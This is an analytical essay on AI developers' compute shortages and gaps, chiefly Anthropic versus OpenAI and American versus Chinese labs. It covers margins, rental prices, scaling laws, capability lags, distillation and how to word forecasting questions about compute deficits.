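Anthropic wrote in the filing that it had consistently worked in an environment where "customer demand exceeds available compute" (quoted in The Tribune). The claim makes Anthropic look good as it prepares to sell shares, but companies can be sued over false statements in such documents. The main weakness is that Anthropic did not say how much demand went unmet or at what price it measured that demand. The amount of compute available to customers also depends on Anthropic's own decisions, since most of its compute went to research and internal use.

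By Downing's figures, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs. It could still be unable to serve everyone, because that margin covers only the requests it answers and leaves out the unanswered requests that make up the shortage.

Suppose a developer serves 100 units of demand at a cost of $1 each and sells them for $7, a margin of 86 percent. If its customers want 120 units, it is 20 short and loses $6 of potential profit on each. Its margin doesn't fall, because the lost sales don't appear in its accounts. If it rents chips for the missing 20 units at three times its usual cost, it earns $4 on each, so its profit rises from $600 to $680 but its margin falls to 81 percent. A company with high margins therefore has a good reason to buy expensive compute when customers are waiting, and Anthropic could be right to do so even though its results looked worse.

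A shortage can push up the margin. A developer with more customers than chips doesn't need to offer discounts, and its serving chips sit idle less often. But high margins don't prove a shortage, since a company with a popular product and few good rivals would have them even without one.

The slowdown in the third quarter is the best reason to doubt that Anthropic was held back by supply alone. Revenue grew by $5.4 billion, compared with $6.8 billion the quarter before, even though the company had bought extra compute. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and its other products is nearing saturation. Large customers such as Meta and Microsoft were also pushing their staff to use in-house tools. A compute shortage and weaker demand may both have contributed to the slowdown, since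 Anthropic could have been turning away requests at midday while some of its customers were using Claude less than they had in June.

OpenAI also reported shortages, though it had the larger fleet of the two at the end of 2025. Use of its models by other companies' software grew from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion by the end of March 2026. At that pace, use would grow about sixfold in a year, while OpenAI's fleet grew about 4.5-fold in 2025. Tokens are a rough measure of compute, but when use grows that quickly, even the developer with the larger fleet can run short.

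Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI's new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, took OpenAI's September prices for always-on assistants as a sign that the company was still short of compute. Around the start of November, Altman spoke of a "very supply constrained environment" while arguing that memory chips would do more good in data centers than in people's own computers. OpenAI wants investors to fund a huge expansion, so such remarks deserve less weight than Friar's account of the projects it had shelved.

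### Did the shortage ease in the autumn?

In April, Bank of America's analysts expected demand for compute to exceed supply until at least 2029. By late November, some sellers were struggling to find customers. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply". An executive at a company that runs models for others said rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40 percent in a few weeks, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese summary of that reporting. At an event for trading chip contracts, 59 percent of participants wanted to sell and 23 percent wanted to buy.

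The price indexes fell much less. The on-demand rent for a B200 dropped 8.8 percent between November 8 and 24. If it had held steady from late October until then, the drop would still leave it at about twice its January level. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* cites a TechCrunch report that three index providers saw fairly stable prices, which could mean that chips were held by companies that didn't need them, rather than that demand was weak. Most of that data comes from specialised cloud companies, though, not the large providers that dominate the market.

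Some of the sellers were AI developers. A broker said one well-known startup was reselling compute it didn't need even though its main business brought in tens of millions of dollars a month. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* raises the question of whether such companies committed to too much compute. These companies are far smaller than OpenAI and Anthropic, so their spare servers don't show that OpenAI and Anthropic have enough.

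New supply explains part of the fall in rents. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points to American restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips, which may free up capacity for American developers, and to the large amount of other compute coming up for rent. Either would ease a shortage even if demand did not fall.

The most direct evidence about Anthropic is a SemiAnalysis report, cited by Sen in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, that Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips from SpaceX. SpaceX is offering them to new customers from early 2027 at around $5 an hour, below the market price of $6.53, and has cut its Blackwell rents for smaller customers by 20 to 35 percent. The H200s are only 2 or 3 percent of the fleet that Anthropic's third-quarter spending suggests, and about 6,000 newer GB300s could replace them, based on Epoch AI's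 index of agentic capacity. So not renewing the lease fits Anthropic's plan to replace short-term compute at least as well as it fits weak demand. Musk, who wants to keep Anthropic as a customer, said it might want another 10 gigawatts.

The shortage at both companies had probably eased by early December, mainly because extra compute was easier to get, but there is no good evidence that it had ended. On November 2, Anthropic still expected to use more short-term compute soon. Fakti's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations* reports that Altman said in November that supply was behind demand for now, but also warned that several chipmakers were counting on the same few buyers.

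Falling token prices make it harder to tell whether a developer is short of inference compute. OpenAI and Anthropic have been cutting prices to win customers from each other, and cheap open models have added to the pressure. ot.gr's *AI* (2026), a Greek summary of an Axios report, says that use of AI has soared while customers' spending on it has slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, chief economist at the payments company Ramp, told Axios that the companies that use AI most were slowing their spending fastest, because a fairly cheap model can now do much of their work. Lower prices bring in more requests, which each developer must serve with chips that still rent for more than they did in January. A developer can therefore stay short of inference compute even when its revenue stops growing.

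## When is a developer short of training compute, and does it then fall behind?

A shortage of research compute is harder to see from outside than a shortage of inference compute, because its only visible effect may be a weaker or later model the following year. The shortage can mean that the developer's largest connected cluster is too small for the final training run it wants, that its research fleet is too small for all its experiments, or that each researcher has too few chips.

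### The largest connected cluster

Because the chips in a final training run have to share one fast network, the number of chips on that network determines how long the run takes:

days = FLOP ÷ (chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization × 86,400)

The 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. A run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s, each with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, takes about 78 days at 30 percent utilization. On 50,000 H100s it takes about 156 days. Both runs use about 7.8 million chip-days, so they cost the same at the same rent per chip-day, but the developer with the smaller cluster gets its model eleven weeks later.

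A small cluster therefore delays a model but doesn't make it impossible. Better engineering can reduce the delay. Raising utilization from 30 to 40 percent would shorten the 78-day run by almost three weeks.

Developers limit how long a training run lasts because they mostly fix their data and methods before it starts, so a model that took a year to train would be out of date by the end. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, gives outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs. In 120 days, 100,000 H100s can do about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 50,000 can do half of that. A developer with fewer chips that keeps to a 120-day limit therefore does a smaller training run instead of finishing late.

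Anthropic doesn't seem to have been near this limit with most of its 2026 models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 39 days on 100,000 H100s, and Amazon's Indiana campus alone is more than four times that size. Some of the other 2026 models may have taken more, and Anthropic may be training much bigger models that it hasn't released.

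Smaller developers need far less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, which 5,000 H100s could perform in 45 days.

These times are underestimates when training includes reinforcement learning, which gets fewer operations out of each chip-hour. But the model can generate its practice attempts on racks spread across many sites, so that part of the work doesn't need the big network.

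### Compute for experiments

Experiments use most of a developer's research compute, and a developer can be short of chips for them even if its largest cluster is big enough for any final run it plans. Experiments need so much compute partly because some improvements barely show up in small tests. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which a model uses only some of its weights for each token. In the example, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

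At 30 percent utilization, 1,000 H100s would finish the small test in under six minutes but take about 13 months to finish the large one. A developer with only those chips would see the factor of 1.1 and might drop an idea that could have cut the compute needed for a large run by three quarters. Researchers can partly compensate by testing at several sizes and extrapolating, but this is riskier when the largest test is small.

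The final run also takes chips away from experiments. A developer with 100,000 research chips on one network could stop its experiments and use all the chips for the 78-day run, or use half the chips for 156 days and continue half of its experiments. Google paused some research projects in 2024, which suggests that it faced this choice.

### Compute per researcher

Compute per researcher is a developer's research compute divided by the number of people who use it. Suppose A has 100,000 research chips and 1,000 researchers, and B has 150,000 chips and 3,000 researchers. B can run more experiments in total, but it has 50 chips per researcher, while A has 100. B's researchers will wait longer for results, and hiring more of them will help B less than it would help A.

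None of the five large American developers publishes this ratio. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* offers a rough substitute. It estimates that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour, and takes this as a sign that OpenAI considers compute more important. This is weak evidence about research if, as seems likely, the compute figure includes the compute that serves customers.

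The same essay argues that extra talent can't make up for missing compute. In the group's model, a research workforce 1,000 times larger, with every member as good as the best human researchers, speeds up progress only 25-fold because experiments run short of chips. The essay concludes that a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent would barely matter, but this doesn't follow from the model's numbers. If each percentage increase in talent had the same effect at every scale, a fourfold advantage would make research almost twice as fast. The speedup would probably be larger, because bottlenecks usually matter less when the workforce is small.

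Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of demand for chips. Coding agents write experiments faster, which gives each researcher more to run, so a developer can become shorter of research compute even if its staff and chip fleet stay the same size.

### Why less compute should mean weaker models

Developers measure pre-training with the loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. They have found that the loss falls in a predictable way as the compute for a run grows, along a curve called a scaling law:

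loss = floor + A × compute^(−b)

The floor is the loss from the part of the text that no model could predict, and A and b depend on the data and the methods. If b were 0.1, a developer with ten times as much compute would reduce the part of its loss above the floor by 21 percent, while halving its original compute would increase that part by 7 percent. With the same methods, less compute always means a higher loss, but the increase is small for a developer that is moderately behind.

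The AI Futures Project applied a similar argument to countries. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent, and it expected these shares to hold through 2027. It also estimated that American export controls made compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. It still predicted that China would be only three to six months behind, because in its scenario China pools most of its chips in one project with 10 percent of the world's compute. The leading American project would have 15 to 20 percent, so the Chinese project would have 33 to 50 percent less compute.

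That pooling had not visibly begun by the spring of 2026, when Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were all still releasing their own models. The gaps between individual developers were much larger than in the scenario. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Developers with little compute also have less money for chips, even where export controls let them buy some. Epoch AI found in October that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue.

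### How far behind are Chinese developers?

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI ranks models with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have been an average of four months behind since January. Many of these models are Chinese.

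A Stanford University report quoted in Business Today (2026) seems to contradict all of this. It calls the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed" because Anthropic's top model led by only 2.7 percent in March. But a small percentage can mean a delay of months. Epoch AI's four-month lag for open-weight models corresponds to eight points on the ECI, about 5 percent of the score of the best models this spring.

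The length of a lag also depends on how the analyst calculates it, because developers release models at irregular intervals. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three methods. Comparing the lagging model with the frontier model just above it makes the lag too short, and comparing it with the one just below makes the lag too long. The third method, which scaling01 prefers, is to fit a smooth line through the frontier.

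Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, with a score of 151.6, shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Gemini 3 Pro had scored slightly higher five months earlier, and GPT-5 had scored slightly lower more than eight months earlier. A straight line between those two models puts Kimi K2.6 about seven months behind. That estimate is approximate, because Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159 and overlaps the interval for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days later, which starts at 155.

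The lag seems to be longer in hacking skills. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) describes a British and American study from July in which Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, scored 32.2 percent, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent. In October, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model, from Z.ai, six to seven months behind in these skills.

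### How a developer can do more with less

A seven-month lag is short for developers with a tenth of their rivals' compute. Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train particular models show how much these developers have caught up.

| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
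| Grok 4 | SpaceXAI (then xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the training compute. It also scored about as well as Grok 4 with less than an eightieth of Grok 4's compute. Epoch AI marks its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the gaps in compute to be as small as the gaps in scores.

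Software progress explains some of this, because better data and methods let a developer train an equally good model with less compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public datasets and methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over those six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two effects multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. The runs were tiny, at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the benchmarks were fairly easy, so the rate is only a rough guide to large models.

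At 1.9-fold a year, public progress in pre-training would take almost four years to make up for an elevenfold gap in compute. It therefore explains little of how Kimi K2.5 came so close to GPT-5 in six months. Moonshot may have gained more from reinforcement learning, which these tests leave out. It may also have had better ideas than its rivals, or learned from them.

Epoch AI doubts that developers with little compute have better ideas on average. It notes that OpenAI and Google, which have always had plenty of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. They can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the gap remains after adjusting for local prices.

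Copying published ideas helps developers with less compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several developers followed within months, some with several times less compute. But developers with more compute copy too, especially from open models, and a developer that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a new model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai also still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't removed their need to do research.

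### DeepSeek's $6 million

Much of the doubt about whether compute matters dates from DeepSeek's success at the start of 2025. DeepSeek had estimated that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $6 million. R1, a reasoning model built on V3, briefly matched the best American system in February 2025, and its apparently low cost alarmed investors in American AI companies.

DeepSeek's $6 million figure is the price of renting about 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 an hour. It covers only the final training run of V3. It leaves out staff, the further training that turned V3 into R1, and the earlier research and test runs, which are probably the biggest omission.

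The AI Futures Project says DeepSeek's real cost was probably closer to $1.6 billion, which corrects the impression that it had almost no chips. But the essay also says DeepSeek bought a large number of chips just before export controls took effect, so the figure most likely covers a whole fleet rather than the cost of training one model. A fleet can train many models over several years. Comparing training operations is fairer. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. R1 therefore seems to have been a very efficient model, but DeepSeek still needed a large fleet to develop it.

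### How much does distillation help?

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of doing this with Claude. People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains, partly because nobody outside these companies knows how well their models would have done without it.

Epoch AI thinks distillation is the best explanation for how developers with little compute keep up. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models from Alibaba, the largest, with 32 billion weights, scored 62 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5 percent for R1 itself. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, scored only 34 percent, so a model that is too small can't hold the stronger model's knowledge.

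A developer doesn't need many outputs to distill a model. Distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Those 100 billion tokens would cost $5 million at $50 per million output tokens, the price Anthropic later charged for Claude Fable 5, its most expensive public model at the time. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year, so the tokens would have added less than 4 percent to that spending.

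Estimates of the compute that distillation saves are rough. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size using a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. From this and a few similar cases, Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap "several times" smaller but doesn't close it. It cautions that distilled models often do better on benchmarks than in general use, and that they probably can't learn to reason across many kinds of task without large-scale reinforcement learning.

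A developer can also only distil a model it can access. This may partly explain why the lag is longer in hacking skills. Because of the limits on access to Mythos and the filters on Fable 5, rivals could learn much less about hacking than about ordinary programming from Anthropic's best models. Chinese developers may instead have trained less for hacking. A better test of whether access matters would be whether the general lag grows as American developers keep more of their best models to themselves.

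### What OpenAI's training loss shows

OpenAI has far more compute than any Chinese developer, but for years it got little improvement in pre-training from it. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed the loss of the company's base models (its models after pre-training and before reinforcement learning) on OpenAI's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the newest models. A loss of 0.91 means roughly that the model gave the correct next token a probability of 40 percent. The model that began producing OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs had a loss of 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of about 47 percent.

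Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures for the AI evaluation group METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A scaling law alone can't produce this acceleration if compute grows at a steady rate, because each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss that can still be removed, and that remainder keeps shrinking.

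In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that before the break, OpenAI's fleet had grown about 17-fold in two years, while the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. gw's explanation is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and that once it solved the problems, it could apply two years of research at once and use a fleet that had long been big enough for larger runs. This fits fairly well with OpenAI's own explanation. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to AI that helps with the work.

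If gw is right, OpenAI had enough chips for its final runs in 2024 and 2025 but lacked a method that worked at that size. The size of its fleet would then have been a poor guide to the loss of its next base model, although the larger fleet probably allowed the loss to fall so quickly once the method worked.

OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years anyway, because the company put compute into reinforcement learning. According to IT之家, Kaplan pointed out that GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, and o3 has 0.902. On a version of the ECI that Anthropic uses internally, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss of 0.876 but scores only 137. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss, but their scores rise from 130 to 140. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still calls loss an excellent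 research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training.

Comparing models' loss could eventually make it much easier to test whether compute gaps matter, but few developers measure loss in the same way. Microsoft can compare its loss with OpenAI's because it has access to OpenAI's test data and splits text into the same tokens. Its MAI-2 base model scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If developers published comparable loss figures and the FLOP used in each run, outsiders could see how much of a difference in loss came from compute and how much from better methods.

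### Which gap best matches the lags?

The compute used in the final training run is a poor predictor of how models from different developers will score. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's final run used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5's, but Grok 4 scored lower.

Large gaps in research compute match the lags better. Z.ai is the best documented case. In the first half of 2025, it spent on research compute at less than a twentieth of OpenAI's rate for the year. In April 2026, its GLM-5.1 scored 149.9, almost exactly what GPT-5 had scored eight months earlier. Copying and distillation are probably the main reasons the lag wasn't longer.

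Smaller gaps are different. The table lists the fleets of the four largest developers at the end of 2025 and their highest-scoring public models in Epoch AI's data at the end of April 2026.

| Developer | Fleet (million H100e) | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 |
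| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | Muse Spark | 155.1 |

The match between the two rankings is weaker evidence than it looks, because the intervals of all four scores overlap and DeepMind is ahead of Anthropic by less than half a point. The comparison also leaves out Mythos, which Anthropic considered much stronger than Opus 4.7 but had not released to the public. Including it would probably have put Anthropic well above third place.

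Anthropic's later progress is also hard to explain by its relative compute. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI and taken the lead, although it still spends less on compute. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both speedups came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later.

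*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, summarises a METR study of Anthropic. The study found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing AI research. Compute may also have contributed, since Anthropic's fleet grew faster than OpenAI's in 2025. These changes came at about the same time, so their timing doesn't show how much each contributed. If METR is right, the compute that runs agents for a developer's own staff may matter as much as the chips for experiments, but comparisons of research compute leave out the agents' share.

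Of the compute gaps that outsiders can estimate, gaps in research compute have matched capability lags best, but only when one developer had at least ten times as much as another. That evidence comes mainly from Z.ai and MiniMax. Both face export controls and can learn from stronger American models, so we can't tell from their lags how far behind a tenfold gap would put a developer without those influences. No published data connect cluster size or compute per researcher to a lag. SpaceXAI doesn't fit the pattern well. It had several hundred thousand H100 equivalents in 2025, yet Moonshot overtook Grok 4 within seven months with a small fraction of its training compute.

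## How should a forecast about a compute deficit be worded?

A forecast that a compute gap will close needs a gap that people can measure, as does a test of whether the gap holds a developer back. The question "Will Anthropic close its compute deficit with OpenAI?" doesn't specify a measure, so two forecasters who agree on how fast both companies are growing can start from different measures of the deficit and give dates more than a year apart.

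Suppose Anthropic's compute grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, the rates at which Epoch AI estimates that their spending is growing. Anthropic then gains on OpenAI by a factor of 4/3 each year, and the time until the two are equal is

years to parity = ln(1/r) ÷ ln(4/3)

where r is the starting ratio of Anthropic's compute to OpenAI's.

| Starting ratio | What it measures | Starting point | Years to parity | Date of parity |
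|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | Spending in 2025, press reports | Middle of 2025 | 3.0 | Middle of 2028 |
| 0.45 | Spending in 2025, with Anthropic's own figure | Middle of 2025 | 2.8 | Spring 2028 |
| 0.68 | H100e in use | End of 2025 | 1.3 | Spring 2027 |

The spending rows have held up well so far. The formula gives a ratio of 56 to 60 percent for 2026, and the two companies are on course for about 57 percent if OpenAI keeps to its plan.

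The H100e row is much less reliable, because it applies growth in spending to chips. A fleet grows only as fast as spending divided by price. If Anthropic's average price per H100e-hour rises by a third in a year and OpenAI's doesn't change, fourfold spending buys Anthropic three times the chips, and the gap never closes. On the rough prices used earlier for Anthropic's short-term compute, its average price in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 50 percent higher than in December. OpenAI's price probably rose less, since the vast majority of its compute is on five-year contracts, according to SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel in the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. If both fleets triple every year, as Dwarkesh assumes for the leading developers, Anthropic's stays at 68 percent of OpenAI's.

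Small errors in the growth rates can also change the forecast a lot. If Anthropic's fleet grows 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, the time to reach parity from a ratio of 0.68 rises from 1.3 years to 2.5.

### A checklist

A forecaster can prevent most of these disagreements by settling eight points before giving a probability.

| Point to settle | What people confuse | Wording that settles it |
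|---|---|---|
| Developers | A lab and its parent company | "Google DeepMind" or "Google" |
| Scope | Research, inference and total compute | "all compute, for research and inference" |
| Gap or shortage | Having less than a rival and having less than customers want | "Anthropic's total divided by OpenAI's" |
| Boundary rule | Owned and rented chips; signed and running capacity; third-party inference | "chips it can run work on, rented or owned" |
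| Unit | H100e, IT power, building power, dollars | "H100e at peak 8-bit speed" |
| Date or period | One day, a quarter, a year | "on December 31, 2027" |
| Source | Company accounts, press reports, outside estimates | "the first Epoch AI estimate that covers that date" |
| Threshold | A real change and a measurement error | "at least 10 percent more" |

Epoch AI's estimates of chip users are the best source for a question about fleets, because they cover all five developers with one set of definitions. But Epoch AI changes its methods, and according to its documentation, it counts third-party inference for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. A question based on these estimates should therefore specify the version, use its counting rules, and be void if Epoch AI has published nothing by a set date.

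The threshold needs the most care. Epoch AI's intervals are wide enough that Anthropic may already have matched OpenAI at the end of 2025, so a threshold at parity lies within the measurement error. If Anthropic is truly 10 percent behind when Epoch AI next measures, and the errors are as large as they are now, the published estimates would still put Anthropic level or ahead about 35 percent of the time. Requiring a 10 percent lead would reduce that to about 23 percent, but the estimates would then more often miss a small lead that is real.

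For spending, the threshold can sit at parity, because the two ratios for 2025 differ by only 3 percentage points.

### One question rewritten as three

These versions of the Anthropic question would each be void if the named source had published nothing by the end of 2028.

1. Will Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for calendar year 2027, in its annual report, be at least as large as OpenAI's compute spending that year, in OpenAI's accounts or, failing those, in The Wall Street Journal?
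2. Will Epoch AI's central estimate of the H100e that Anthropic uses on December 31, 2027 be at least 10 percent higher than its central estimate for OpenAI, in the first version that covers that date?
3. Will short-term compute make up less than 10 percent of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for October to December 2027, in its financial reports?

With fourfold and threefold growth, Anthropic's spending in 2027 would be 75 to 80 percent of OpenAI's, so the spending question would resolve no. Its fleet at the end of that year would be 121 percent of OpenAI's, so the fleet question would resolve yes. A journalist could then report, with good evidence, either that Anthropic had closed its deficit or that it hadn't.

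The question about short-term compute is about a shortage, and neither ratio determines its answer. Short-term compute was about half of Anthropic's bill in the third quarter of 2026, so a fall below 10 percent would be a large change. Anthropic could reach that level while still far behind OpenAI, if it had booked enough long-term capacity for its own customers. It could also overtake OpenAI and still be buying expensive chips at short notice. The short-term share would not reveal a shortage that Anthropic handled by turning customers away.

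Changing only the period a forecast covers can reverse the answer. If Anthropic's spending was 70 percent of OpenAI's in the third quarter of 2026, as roughly estimated earlier, the same growth rates give 90 percent for 2027 as a whole but 100 percent for its last quarter.

No good version exists yet for research compute, because neither company publishes a separate figure for it.

### OpenAI's projections

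OpenAI's April 2026 memo to investors included projections as well as figures for 2025. Kim reports that OpenAI expected Anthropic to have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027. OpenAI projected a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for itself in 2027 and planned 30 by 2030.

OpenAI also wrote that its lead was "widening". Its own numbers support that if the lead is measured as a difference, but not necessarily if it is measured as a ratio. The difference was 0.5 gigawatts in 2025 and would be at least 2 gigawatts in 2027, even with Anthropic at 8 and OpenAI at 10. In that case, though, Anthropic's capacity would rise from 74 percent of OpenAI's in 2025 to 80 percent. With Anthropic at 7 and OpenAI at 12, it would fall to 58 percent.

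The projection for Anthropic at the end of 2026 looks accurate so far. The estimate of 1.9 to 2.4 million H100e for the third quarter comes to about 2.2 to 2.8 gigawatts at the efficiency of Anthropic's 2025 fleet. If the fleet kept growing at the implied pace, it would end the year with roughly 2.9 to 4.3 gigawatts. But nobody outside Anthropic will be able to score the projection properly, because Anthropic reports its compute in dollars and OpenAI didn't specify whether its figure included cooling or third-party inference.

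OpenAI's projection for itself is easier to check, because OpenAI discloses its year-end capacity. To grow from 1.9 gigawatts to between 10 and 12 by the end of 2027, increasing by the same factor each year, it needs about 4.4 to 4.8 gigawatts at the end of 2026. A much lower figure this January would mean it was behind schedule. It will be harder to judge whether the projection came true, since "in 2027" could refer to any day of that year.

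Reporters can also get the date wrong when they repeat a forecast. *KI-Wettrennen eskaliert*, an article on the German news site wallstreet-online, dated both 2027 projections to 2026. A forecaster who relied on it would conclude that OpenAI expected its capacity to grow more than fivefold in one year.

OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it had met its goal of 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States by 2029, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. It was counting contracted capacity, including 3 gigawatts signed for in the previous 90 days. Four months earlier, it had 1.9 gigawatts running worldwide. A question about whether OpenAI would "have" 10 gigawatts by 2029 could therefore have resolved yes more than two years early, before most of the chips were installed.

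Contracted chips become usable gradually. According to Epoch AI, lenders will pay for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips for Anthropic in about 16 stages over a little more than a year. The lenders expect to have paid about $24 billion of the $34.5 billion total by the summer of 2027. If chips arrive in step with the money, about 70 percent of the capacity will have arrived by then. A forecast question dated June 30, 2027 would therefore have a different answer for signed capacity than for running capacity.

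### Projections by analysts

Patel forecast in March 2026 that Anthropic would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, including capacity used for its models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and that OpenAI would have about the same or slightly more. Earlier in the interview, he said OpenAI would have "way more access to compute" by then. The two statements may both be right if the earlier one counted only each company's own contracts, but a forecasting question that didn't specify whether to count cloud partners' compute could be scored either way.

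Patel's figure for Anthropic is probably too high. He put the cost of renting a gigawatt at roughly $10 billion a year, and his interviewer put it at $10 billion to $13 billion. Those prices fit the end of 2025, when OpenAI was paying about $12.6 billion per gigawatt and Anthropic about $9 billion. At those prices, Anthropic's bill for the third quarter of 2026 would correspond to 3 to 4 gigawatts, but its real capacity was probably lower because of the premium on short-term compute. If OpenAI spent $14 billion in the quarter, the same method gives it 4.3 to 5.6 gigawatts, so Patel's forecast for OpenAI may turn out about right.

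Patel's mistake seems to be the margin he assumed. He expected Anthropic to add $6 billion of annualised revenue a month, or $60 billion over ten months, and estimated that serving this would take $40 billion of compute a year, or 4 gigawatts. Revenue grew faster than that, but Anthropic spent only about 15 cents on serving each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, not the 67 cents he had assumed. At 15 cents, serving the extra $60 billion needs less than 1 gigawatt. Even a correct revenue forecast can give a poor compute forecast if the assumed margin is wrong.

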